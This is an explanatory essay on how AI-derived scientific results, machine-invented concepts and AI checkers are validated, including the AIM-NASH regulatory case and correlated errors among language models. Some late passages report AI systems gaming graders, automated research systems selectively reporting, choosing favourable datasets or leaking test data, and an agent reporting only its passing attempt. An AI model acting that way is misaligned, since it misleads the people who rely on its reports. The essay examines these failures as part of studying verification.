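The tool passed on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, but a kappa of 0.42 is still low. The reference grades probably limit how high the kappa can go, since two expert panels in another study reached a kappa of only 0.46 with each other on inflammation.

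The improvements may also matter less than they seem to. In a 2015 study that the EMA cites, Angulo and colleagues found that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with patients' long-term health. The tool was no better than a pathologist at assessing fibrosis.

#### The conditions

In February 2025, the EMA adopted its first opinion on an AI tool, AIM-NASH. Under the agreed context of use, the tool may help a single central pathologist choose patients and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH treatments, using slides scanned on one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2. Hospitals cannot cite the opinion to justify diagnosing their own patients with the tool.

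The opinion covers only the "locked" version that the EMA assessed. A company submitting a drug for approval must document every later change to the tool, and a major change may require a new qualification. PathAI must also monitor the tool's performance, which may get worse as patients or laboratory methods change.

The evidence was weakest for mild disease. Fewer than 1 per cent of the test biopsies had no fibrosis. Pathologists with the tool scored 0.50 at separating the two mildest stages from the rest, while those without it scored 0.54, and the margin of uncertainty was too wide to rule out a shortfall of more than 0.1. The EMA accepted this weakness because trials mostly recruit patients with more advanced disease, and PathAI agreed to collect more mild cases. A laboratory would need new evidence to use the tool for screening the general public.

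The FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, also qualifying an AI tool for drug development for the first time. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any company can use it within the agreed context without a fresh review of the tool. PathAI, the tool's maker, originally proposed in its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* that the scores serve as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. The agencies qualified the tool for a smaller role, as an aid for reading biopsies.

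#### What the pathologist still does

The FDA says pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. They examine the whole slide, check that the sample is usable, look for signs of other diseases, and accept or reject each grade.

In practice, pathologists have less freedom than this suggests. Under the procedure that the EMA reviewed, a pathologist whose score differs from the tool's by one grade accepts the tool's score. If the scores differ by two grades, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands. Ballooning has only three grades, so a pathologist can overrule the tool on it only if one scores it as absent and the other gives it the maximum grade.

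The grades differed by one in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, and by two in less than 2 per cent. This explains why AIM-NASH alone did almost exactly as well as AIM-NASH with a pathologist. The pathologist is useful for catching spoiled samples, unexpected diseases and gross errors, but adds almost nothing to the accuracy of ordinary grades.

The rule matters because a trial may count a one-grade improvement in fibrosis as a success. If the tool makes such errors equally often in treated and untreated patients, they will mostly make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one. An error caused by the drug, perhaps because it changes how the tissue looks, would be worse. The EMA advises companies to check whether a drug's effect changes when they replace the human scores for the rejected slides with the tool's scores.

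PathAI also applied the tool, without a pathologist, to slides from five earlier trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, its readings showed a statistically significant benefit that the trial pathologists' readings had not. In a trial of semaglutide, its readings made the lower doses look less effective. The changes went in both directions, which reassured the EMA. But nobody can tell from the slides which reading was right, because the only standard for judging a reading is the opinion of other pathologists.

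PathAI's *A New Path Forward* explains that the American qualification covers trials for accelerated approval. This route allows a drug onto the market based on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, while the company runs further trials to confirm that benefit. Claxton and colleagues recommend this kind of approval, in which research continues, in some circumstances. If the biopsy results were misleading, the later trials should show it.

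### A biomarker with no known biology

AIM-NASH makes predictions in terms that pathologists had defined before the tool existed, such as ballooning and fibrosis. The agencies could therefore ask whether it graded these features as experts do, which they could not ask about a concept made by a machine.

Suppose that a company trains a network on old biopsies and records of what later happened to the patients. It produces a score that predicts liver failure well but doesn't correspond to fat, inflammation, scarring or anything else a pathologist recognises. (Researchers are already trying to read new biomarkers out of trained models.) How much of the regulators' procedure would still work depends on what the company wants to use the score for:

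| Step | To predict who will become ill | To replace illness as the result of a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the question and context of use | Works | Works, if the question is about patients' health and not the score |
| Rate the model risk | Works | Works, and the risk will usually be high |
| Check that the score is repeatable | Works | Works |
| Compare it with a reference | Compare it with later illness | Needs trials that measured both the score and illness |
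| Define the domain of applicability | List the patients and equipment tested | Must also cover types of drug |
| Let a pathologist reject a score | Only for bad samples or other diseases | Only for bad samples or other diseases |

The FDA's draft guidance asks companies to explain how they labelled their data and, where relevant, to describe the reference method behind the test data. If a score only predicts illness, whether patients later became ill can serve as both the label and the reference, and nobody has to know what the score measures. A company could reasonably use the score to recruit people at high risk, as long as the score had correctly predicted illness in new groups of patients.

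The procedure becomes less reliable when the score replaces the outcome. Suppose 30 per cent of patients with a high score develop liver failure within ten years, compared with 5 per cent of those with a low score. A new drug then lowers every trial patient's score from high to low. If the score tracks the disease itself, the drug may have prevented most of the liver failures. But if the network relies partly on fat that happens to accompany the disease, and the drug removes only the fat, 30 per cent may still develop liver failure.

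Biomarkers that doctors understand can fail in this way too. In the 1980s, doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and they had a plausible explanation. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Having an explanation hadn't prevented these deaths, so regulators should want trials that measure both the biomarker and the outcome, whether or not doctors understand the biomarker.

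Knowing the mechanism matters more when a drug is of a new type. If a score is known to measure scar tissue, a scientist can ask whether the drug removes scars or only changes how they look. If nobody knows what the score measures, she can't tell which earlier drugs are similar enough to count as evidence. Someone who used Könemann's equation without knowing its mechanism would have the same problem with acrolein. For a score nobody understands, a regulator would probably have to require separate evidence for each new type of drug.

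Some new measurements fall between these cases. Histoindex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes to measure fibrosis on a continuous scale, using machine learning and an optical technique that needs no stain. Pathologists don't assign such numbers by eye, but people know the numbers are meant to represent scar tissue and can check them against other measurements of it.

For a score with no such connection, a company could start by recording it in trials that already follow patients until they become ill or recover, much as ECMWF ran its AI model alongside the physical one. This would add little cost because the patients have biopsies anyway. But liver disease develops slowly, so it might take many years to collect enough results to justify using the score in place of the illness.

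## Concepts and variables invented by machines

AIM-NASH grades livers on scales that pathologists devised, and the liver score that nobody could interpret was hypothetical. Some real cases come close to the hypothetical one. Researchers have had neural networks choose their own variables for describing a pendulum, and have extracted ideas from a chess program and taught them to world champions.

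### Variables for a double pendulum

Physicists describe a moving system with *state variables*, a set of quantities that fully specifies its condition at a given moment, with none redundant. A swinging pendulum needs two, usually its angle and how fast that angle is changing. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to get a program to find such variables from video alone. A single colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving.

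The team used videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. The method has three steps:

1. A network looks at two consecutive frames and predicts the frames that follow. To do this it has to compress the scene into a much shorter list of numbers, for example 64.
2. Each list is a point in a 64-dimensional space, but the points from one video fill only a thin surface within it. A statistical method estimates how many dimensions that surface has by counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the search distance takes in twice as many points. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and on a four-dimensional surface 16 times.
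3. A second network compresses each list to exactly that many numbers and learns to rebuild the list from them. These few numbers are the new variables.

A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, has four state variables: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The program's estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Ordinary rounding would give five, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, four, because positions and velocities come in pairs.

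Some human physics therefore went into the answer, and the assumption of pairs doesn't hold everywhere. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later paper on similar variables, gives three variables, an odd number, for the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder. The program found 24 variables for the fire and 8 for the lava lamp, but nobody knows the true numbers, so these figures are best treated as rough estimates.

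Long forecasts that passed through the four variables stayed realistic, while forecasts made with 64 or 8,192 numbers soon became blurry. But the researchers had trouble working out what the variables represented. Two seemed to correspond loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match.

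The four variables still partly encoded the familiar quantities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate those quantities from all four together. It estimated each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees on average, but its velocity estimates were much less accurate.

Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. Columbia Engineering concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe, and announced the work under a headline about "alternative physics". However, two sets of variables can look completely different and still describe the same physics.

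### Two descriptions of one spring

In units where a block's mass and the stiffness of the spring it is attached to are both 1, the block on the spring has energy (*x*² + *p*²)/2, where *x* is its distance from the resting point and *p* is its momentum.

The variables *u* = *x* + *p*³ and *v* = *p* also describe the same block. No information is lost, because *x* = *u* − *v*³, and the energy becomes ((*u* − *v*³)² + *v*²)/2.

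| | Using *x* and *p* | Using *u* and *v* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | *x* = 1, *p* = 1 | *u* = 2, *v* = 1 |
| Energy | (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 | ((2 − 1)² + 1²)/2 = 1 |
| Law of motion | *x* changes at the rate *p*, and *p* at the rate −*x* | *u* changes at the rate *v* − 3*uv*² + 3*v*⁵, and *v* at the rate *v*³ − *u* |
| A quarter of a cycle later | *x* = 1, *p* = −1 | *u* = 0, *v* = −1 |
| Where the block is then | 1 | 0 − (−1)³ = 1 |

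The two descriptions agree exactly about where the block will be at every moment and from every starting point, so no held-out test can favour one of them, however much data it uses. The same is true of *x* + *p*⁵ and any other reversible change of variables. Chen's program probably found different variables on each restart because its training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not favour one such set over another.

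*The future of fundamental science*, a review of AI-run research, says that scientists may soon rely on AI strategies for their "empirical payoffs" without fully understanding them. A model's good forecasts can justify relying on it for further forecasts, but a physicist needs other tests to decide whether to build the next theory from *x* or *u*.

### Simpler laws

The obvious reason to prefer *x* and *p* is that they simplify the law of motion, which has two short terms in *x* and *p* but five in *u* and *v*, including a fifth power.

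Researchers can train a model to favour variables that are easier to analyse. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* compares variables found with and without a requirement that they change smoothly over time. The states of the system were "highly disorganized" without the requirement, but with it they followed smooth paths, which are easier to analyse.

But which variables are simplest depends on the system. For a single block, energy and phase (how far the block is through its cycle) are even simpler than *x* and *p*, because the energy never changes and the phase grows at a steady rate. If a second spring joins this block to another one, energy flows back and forth between them. The force in the new spring depends on the distance between the blocks, which is easy to write using positions but messy using energies and phases. Choosing the simplest variables for one block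 therefore complicates the two-block problem.

Which representation is better also depends on its purpose. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the example of the London Underground map, which showed stations in their true positions until 1933 and was too tangled to read in the centre. The diagram that replaced it is better for planning a train journey but worse for deciding whether to walk.

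### Interventions

Good variables also help people predict what will happen if they change something. A sharp tap on the block can raise *p* from 1 to 2 and leave *x* at 1. In the other description, the same tap changes both variables, and *u* jumps from 2 to 9. To raise *v* from 1 to 2 while keeping *u* at 2, someone would have to speed the block up and at the same instant move it to *x* = 2 − 8 = −6. This makes *x* and *p* much more useful to an engineer who wants to predict the effect of a push.

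Researchers can also raise or lower an internal variable in a trained network and see how the output changes, which shows whether the network uses that variable. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper about concepts that only machines may have, cites experiments in which internal features tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

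However, intervening on a network only provides evidence about the network. If raising a feature makes a model predict heart disease, lowering the corresponding quantity in a patient would not necessarily prevent the disease. For example, the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra heartbeats that predict death after a heart attack, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients given a placebo.

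### Transfer, and a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

A concept that works only on the data it came from may be an accident of those data. Position and momentum apply more widely, describing planets as well as springs. Pierucci and colleagues mention a more recent example, the Principal Odor Map, in which a network places molecules with similar smells close together. The map also predicts how smell receptors, brains and behaviour respond in distantly related species, and scientists can use it without naming each of its dimensions.

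Transfer was also the main test in a medical case from 2026. The company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, an AI model trained on human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it, which are chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies investigated what the model relied on.

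The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked the disease to methylation and not to fragment length.

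They then built a simple formula that doesn't need Pleiades. It uses 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. They tested it on 25 people from a different study, alongside similar formulas based on older ideas. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

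| Formula based on | Score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cells the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals are very wide. Fragment length might be barely better than guessing, and the evidence that it beats methylation is weak. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The final formula failed on data from people with Parkinson's disease, scoring 0.51, which may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's.

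Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. "Promising hypothesis" would be more accurate until there are results from larger studies, which Goodfire said were under way.

The biomarker is also less foreign than the pendulum variables. Biologists were already measuring fragment length, and cancer researchers were studying it as a sign of disease, so only the proposed link to Alzheimer's came from the machine. This makes the claim much easier to check, because any suitably equipped laboratory can measure the fragments without access to Pleiades. A regulator could also define a context of use for the test, as it would for other blood tests.

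A concept's transfer to new settings can be a misleading test of its quality. A false signal will carry over to a second hospital if both handle blood samples in the same unusual way. And a concept that applies to only one disease, or one kind of crystal, may still be a good one.

### Recurrence in separately trained models

If several models independently produce the same concept, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. For the double pendulum, the number of variables stayed the same on every restart, but the variables themselves changed.

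*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, even though it had learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

It isn't clear how common this is. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Critics corrected the comparisons for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, though the models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

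Even perfect agreement between models might come from shared training data, which is probably also why AI weather models tend to go wrong on the same events. The best test would be to train a new model on different data. Outsiders can't easily do this for Pleiades because its developers used a large proprietary dataset, according to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*.

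The test can also be too strict. One training run might produce *x* and another *u*, and a researcher who compared the variables one by one would conclude that the runs disagreed. She should instead check whether she can calculate one run's complete set of variables from the other's.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The last test is whether people can learn the concept. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with some of the world's best chess players.

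AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, *c*, which they multiplied by the network's internal activity, *z*, to measure how strongly the concept was present. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse lines that it had considered, and required that at every step

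*c* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *c* · *z*(worse line).

(They reversed the inequality for things AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding.) Of the lists that met this condition, they looked for one with as little in it as possible, so that most entries were zero. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

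This gave them far too many concepts, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter kept only novel concepts, meaning those they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

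Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
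| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this kind of position was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards, but Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the example positions have in common.

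The study has weaknesses besides its small size. When the researchers taught the concepts to a program, they compared the results with teaching it random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have got used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

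The study also scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one, which counted as wrong. Someone who had learned to imitate AlphaZero's style without understanding it would have scored well. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that its choice is a sensible standard, but the study doesn't show that the grandmasters became better at chess.

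The earlier version also includes an intervention test in which the researchers strengthened concepts inside the network. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles that depended on those concepts. The concepts were themes that people had already labelled, so the result supports the researchers' general method more than it supports the new concepts.

A sound concept can fail the learning test because people may find it too complicated or lack the time to absorb it. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the concern that AI could compress changes of scientific framework that used to take generations into years or months. People can also master useless concepts, as astrologers have for thousands of years.

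### Unlikely ideas and unavailable concepts

Writers on this subject often use the word "alien" to mean different things. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use it for ideas that make sense but that nobody is likely to think of. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model. One program scores how plausibly three atoms would fit together in a paper, and another scores how likely existing researchers are to combine them. An "alien" idea scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

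To test the scores, the team used only papers from before 2025 to rank about 1.1 million combinations by plausibility alone. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers in 2025, which is 35.9 times as many as chance would give. Only 29 of the 762 had never appeared in an earlier paper. Giving some weight to unlikelihood raised the number of these new combinations to 40, or 3.24 times chance, but lowered the total to 453. With a very heavy weight on unlikelihood, none of the top 10,000 appeared in a 2025 paper. The most alien suggestions may still be good, since a neglected idea may well take more than a year to reach print.

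Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. (Two of them co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.) The system's suggestions may be surprising, but once someone writes one down, other researchers can understand it and test it in the usual ways.

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in something more radical, a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. They propose three signs of one:

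- researchers can find the same internal structure again and again
- changing it affects what the model does
- attempts to describe it in words give weak or inconsistent results

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers rarely come across such structures because most methods start from a human idea, such as sentiment or refusal, and look for it in the model. They also argue mathematically that there are more ways to divide up a network's internal states than there are finite descriptions. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and models don't use them. The argument allows for concepts that people lack, but they accept that only experiments can show whether models have any.

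The third sign is the hardest to interpret, because a failure to describe something may only mean nobody has found the right description yet. Chen's team could not name two of the pendulum variables, but its small network could still partly recover the angles and velocities from all four. Someone who came across *u* without knowing its formula would find it matched neither position nor momentum, even though it is calculated entirely from those two.

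## When a check is independent

A second training run, or a set of blood samples from a second hospital, can support a machine-made concept only if it would not repeat the mistakes of the first. The same condition applies to the checks in all the earlier cases. People called many of them replication or verification, but the checks varied widely in how much they shared with the systems they tested.

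### What a check shares with the result it tests

This table starts with the checks that shared the most.

| Check | What it shares with the result | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFT calculations on GNoME's crystals | The method that produced the training data | Any consistent error in DFT |
| A separate kernel for a Lean proof | The proof, the formal statement, Lean's rules and sometimes some code | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
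| A second proof of the four-colour theorem | The theory of reducible configurations | A mistake in that theory |
| Synthesis of a crystal by another laboratory | Reference structures, and usually the X-ray technique | A disordered compound that looks like an ordered one |
| An unpublished protein structure | Very little, if the experimenters did not start from a prediction | Errors on kinds of protein that nobody has measured |
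| Tomorrow's weather | Nothing | Errors in weather that has not happened yet |

The order is a poor guide to how far to trust each check. A separate Lean kernel shares almost everything with the official one except its code, yet it provides some of the strongest evidence in any of these cases. The two mainly share a set of logical rules and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a one-line statement that experts had vetted. A mistake in the rules or the statement was unlikely. DFT calculations are a worse check on GNoME because both tend to favour ordered crystals, the error chemists suspected.

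A new experiment can be less independent than a new analysis of the old data. If a second laboratory had repeated the A-Lab's recipes and compared its powders with the same simulated patterns, it would probably have made the same mistakes about novelty. Leeman's group caught those mistakes without making any samples, by checking whether a known disordered compound could explain each pattern.

If forecasters score a prediction against ERA5 and not directly against thermometers, they are partly comparing it with the physical model that filled the gaps in ERA5. The weather itself is independent of both models, but if they share a mistake, it may not show up in the score.

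### The arithmetic of correlated error

Two checkers make independent errors if the wrong claims that get past the first are no more likely than other wrong claims to get past the second. Otherwise, their errors are correlated.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the claims in some field are wrong. Each checker passes every correct claim and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, three checkers will all pass a wrong claim one time in a thousand. Among the claims with three passes, the share that are wrong is

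0.3 × 0.1³ / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.04 per cent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the wrong claims contain a flaw that every checker misses. Each checker still passes 10 per cent of wrong claims overall, so it must pass about 5.3 per cent of those without the flaw. The chance that all three pass a wrong claim is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

and the share of passed claims that are wrong is

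0.3 × 0.0501 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.0501) ≈ 2.1 per cent.

That is about fifty times higher, although testing each checker separately would still have shown a 10 per cent error rate.

| Number of checkers | Wrong claims among those passed, independent errors | The same, with a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| 10 | practically none | 2.1% |

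When checkers share a flaw, those after the second add almost nothing. A single check of a different kind, which passed 10 per cent of wrong claims whatever was wrong with them, would reduce the 2.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the real one is hard to measure. Counting how often checkers agree is not enough, because they also agree when they are all correct. To measure it, someone has to know the correct answers from another source.

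### How often language models make the same mistakes

Exams with an answer key provide such a source, at least when the key is correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted only about 23 per cent of them. Some questions may have been hard enough for every model to miss them for different reasons, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so many models choosing the same wrong answer.

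*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated direct relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A laboratory that switches to a more accurate checker will probably let fewer errors through, but the system under test may also make a larger share of those that remain.

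When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In a test of legal knowledge reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

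These results come from multiple-choice exams, which offer only a few ways to be wrong. Two models that choose the same wrong answers on an exam could still miss different things when they review a scientific paper. So the 87 per cent can't simply replace the 5 per cent in the calculation above. But it is a reason not to assume independence by default, even for models from different companies.

Training can also make a system less independent of its checker. If developers reward a model for pleasing an AI grader, they also reward whatever mistakes the grader overlooks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but the danger is real for any laboratory that uses the same grader in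 training and testing.

### AI judges of research proposals

Referees also have to judge whether research is worth doing, and there is no answer key for that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal the expert preferred in each of 92 pairs.

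The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, and nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to ensure this kind of judgement.

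Some of the models' mistakes had common causes, so a panel of these models would be a poor substitute for one good referee. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had answered the same question.

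The human figure also has limits. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The 77 per cent applies to pairs where an expert felt strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so agreement with the experts does not show that a judgment was right.

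*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions whose soundness human reviewers had scored. It reports that current models have a persistent optimism bias. This is an especially bad fault for checkers to share, because it lets weak work through.

In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap experiments to follow it up. They were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. A team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent built on the same model. (Three language models audited the results, so this study depends somewhat on the ability it questions.)

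AI can still be a very useful checker when it has to point to something specific. People used AI models to find problems in Masullo's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours, and an AI search found real bugs in Lean's kernel. A mathematician can look at the line a model flags and decide whether the objection is correct. An AI reviewer's objections are therefore more useful than its approval, which gives her nothing specific to check.

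### Correct answers that fail the check

Checks also reject correct results. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gives AI agents the tools a physicist would have and tests them on unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. The grading is automatic and based only on the final answer, so an agent that solves a problem correctly will fail if the reference solution is wrong.

Older physics benchmarks contain many faults of this kind. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers to six benchmarks and found many cases where the model was right and the reference solution was wrong. Benchmark faults, such as wrong reference solutions or missing assumptions, accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases they audited. On two of the six benchmarks, the automatic grader was the main problem.

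A fixed answer key gets worse as a check when the models get better. Suppose that 4 per cent of the reference answers in a test are wrong, and take 1,000 questions:

- A model that is right half the time gives 500 wrong answers, and the key rejects about 20 correct ones. Only about 4 per cent of its rejected answers are correct.
- A model that is right 98 per cent of the time gives 20 wrong answers, and the key rejects about 39 correct ones. About two-thirds of its rejected answers are correct.

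The test hasn't changed, but a rejection now means something different. Some of the 160 questions that all 37 language models got wrong may also have had a wrong answer in the key, particularly those where the models gave the same answer.

Requiring more checks causes more correct claims to be rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5 per cent of correct claims, and a claim has to pass three checkers, about 14 per cent of correct claims fail. With ten checkers, about 40 per cent fail. A field that responds to unreliable AI results by adding reviewers may therefore lose a lot of good work without removing the errors that the reviewers share.

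The obvious remedy is to have an expert rework every disputed answer, which is slow. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong also biases the results, since scores can only go up, and answers that match a faulty key or rest on bad reasoning still count as correct. Experts should also recheck a sample of the answers marked correct.

### Leaked answers and hidden failures

*Data leakage* happens when information about the answers to a held-out test reaches the model, perhaps through its training data or the wording of the questions. CASP prevents leakage through training data by using unpublished structures. Leakage through the wording of the questions is easier to overlook.

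*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test in which models choose the better of two courses of action in a long task. In one part of the test, before any filtering, four models could pick the intended answer 76 to 86 per cent of the time from the two options alone. After the researchers removed questions whose options revealed the answer, the models' scores ranged from 35 to 64 per cent.

Attempts to detect leakage can also go wrong. The LessWrong post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* included a figure listing papers that models had supposedly memorised. A commenter pointed out that one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released in October 2025, two months before a paper it was listed as having memorised.

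Selective reporting can make a weak system look strong without any leak. Suppose that an agent produces 20 wrong results, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing some check. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

If the agent reports only that attempt, a reader will think it passed a fairly strict test. Human researchers report selectively too, but they rarely have time for 20 attempts in a night.

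Mo cites a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems that automate research. They found that such systems could choose favourable datasets, misuse measures of success, leak test data into training, or pick the best results afterwards. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and reviewers needed the code and the logs of the whole process to detect them. Even a careful referee who reads only the paper is therefore working from evidence that the system has already selected.

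Companies' own figures have a similar weakness. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of an OpenAI announcement. On the day it appeared, OpenAI lowered the reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, from 4.2 to 2 per cent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to be its best estimates. They may well be, and Astra did better than its predecessor in both versions, but outsiders who have only the announcement can't tell which numbers to use.

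### More results than people can check

Agents can now produce results faster than people can examine them. Mo calls the difference the verification gap and estimates that it could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years, assuming that agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays the same. The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because the doubling refers to the length of tasks that agents can complete, not to the number of claims they make. Some checking also gets faster, as it has in mathematics, but clinical trials and new alloys have no equivalent of the Lean kernel, which checks proofs mechanically.

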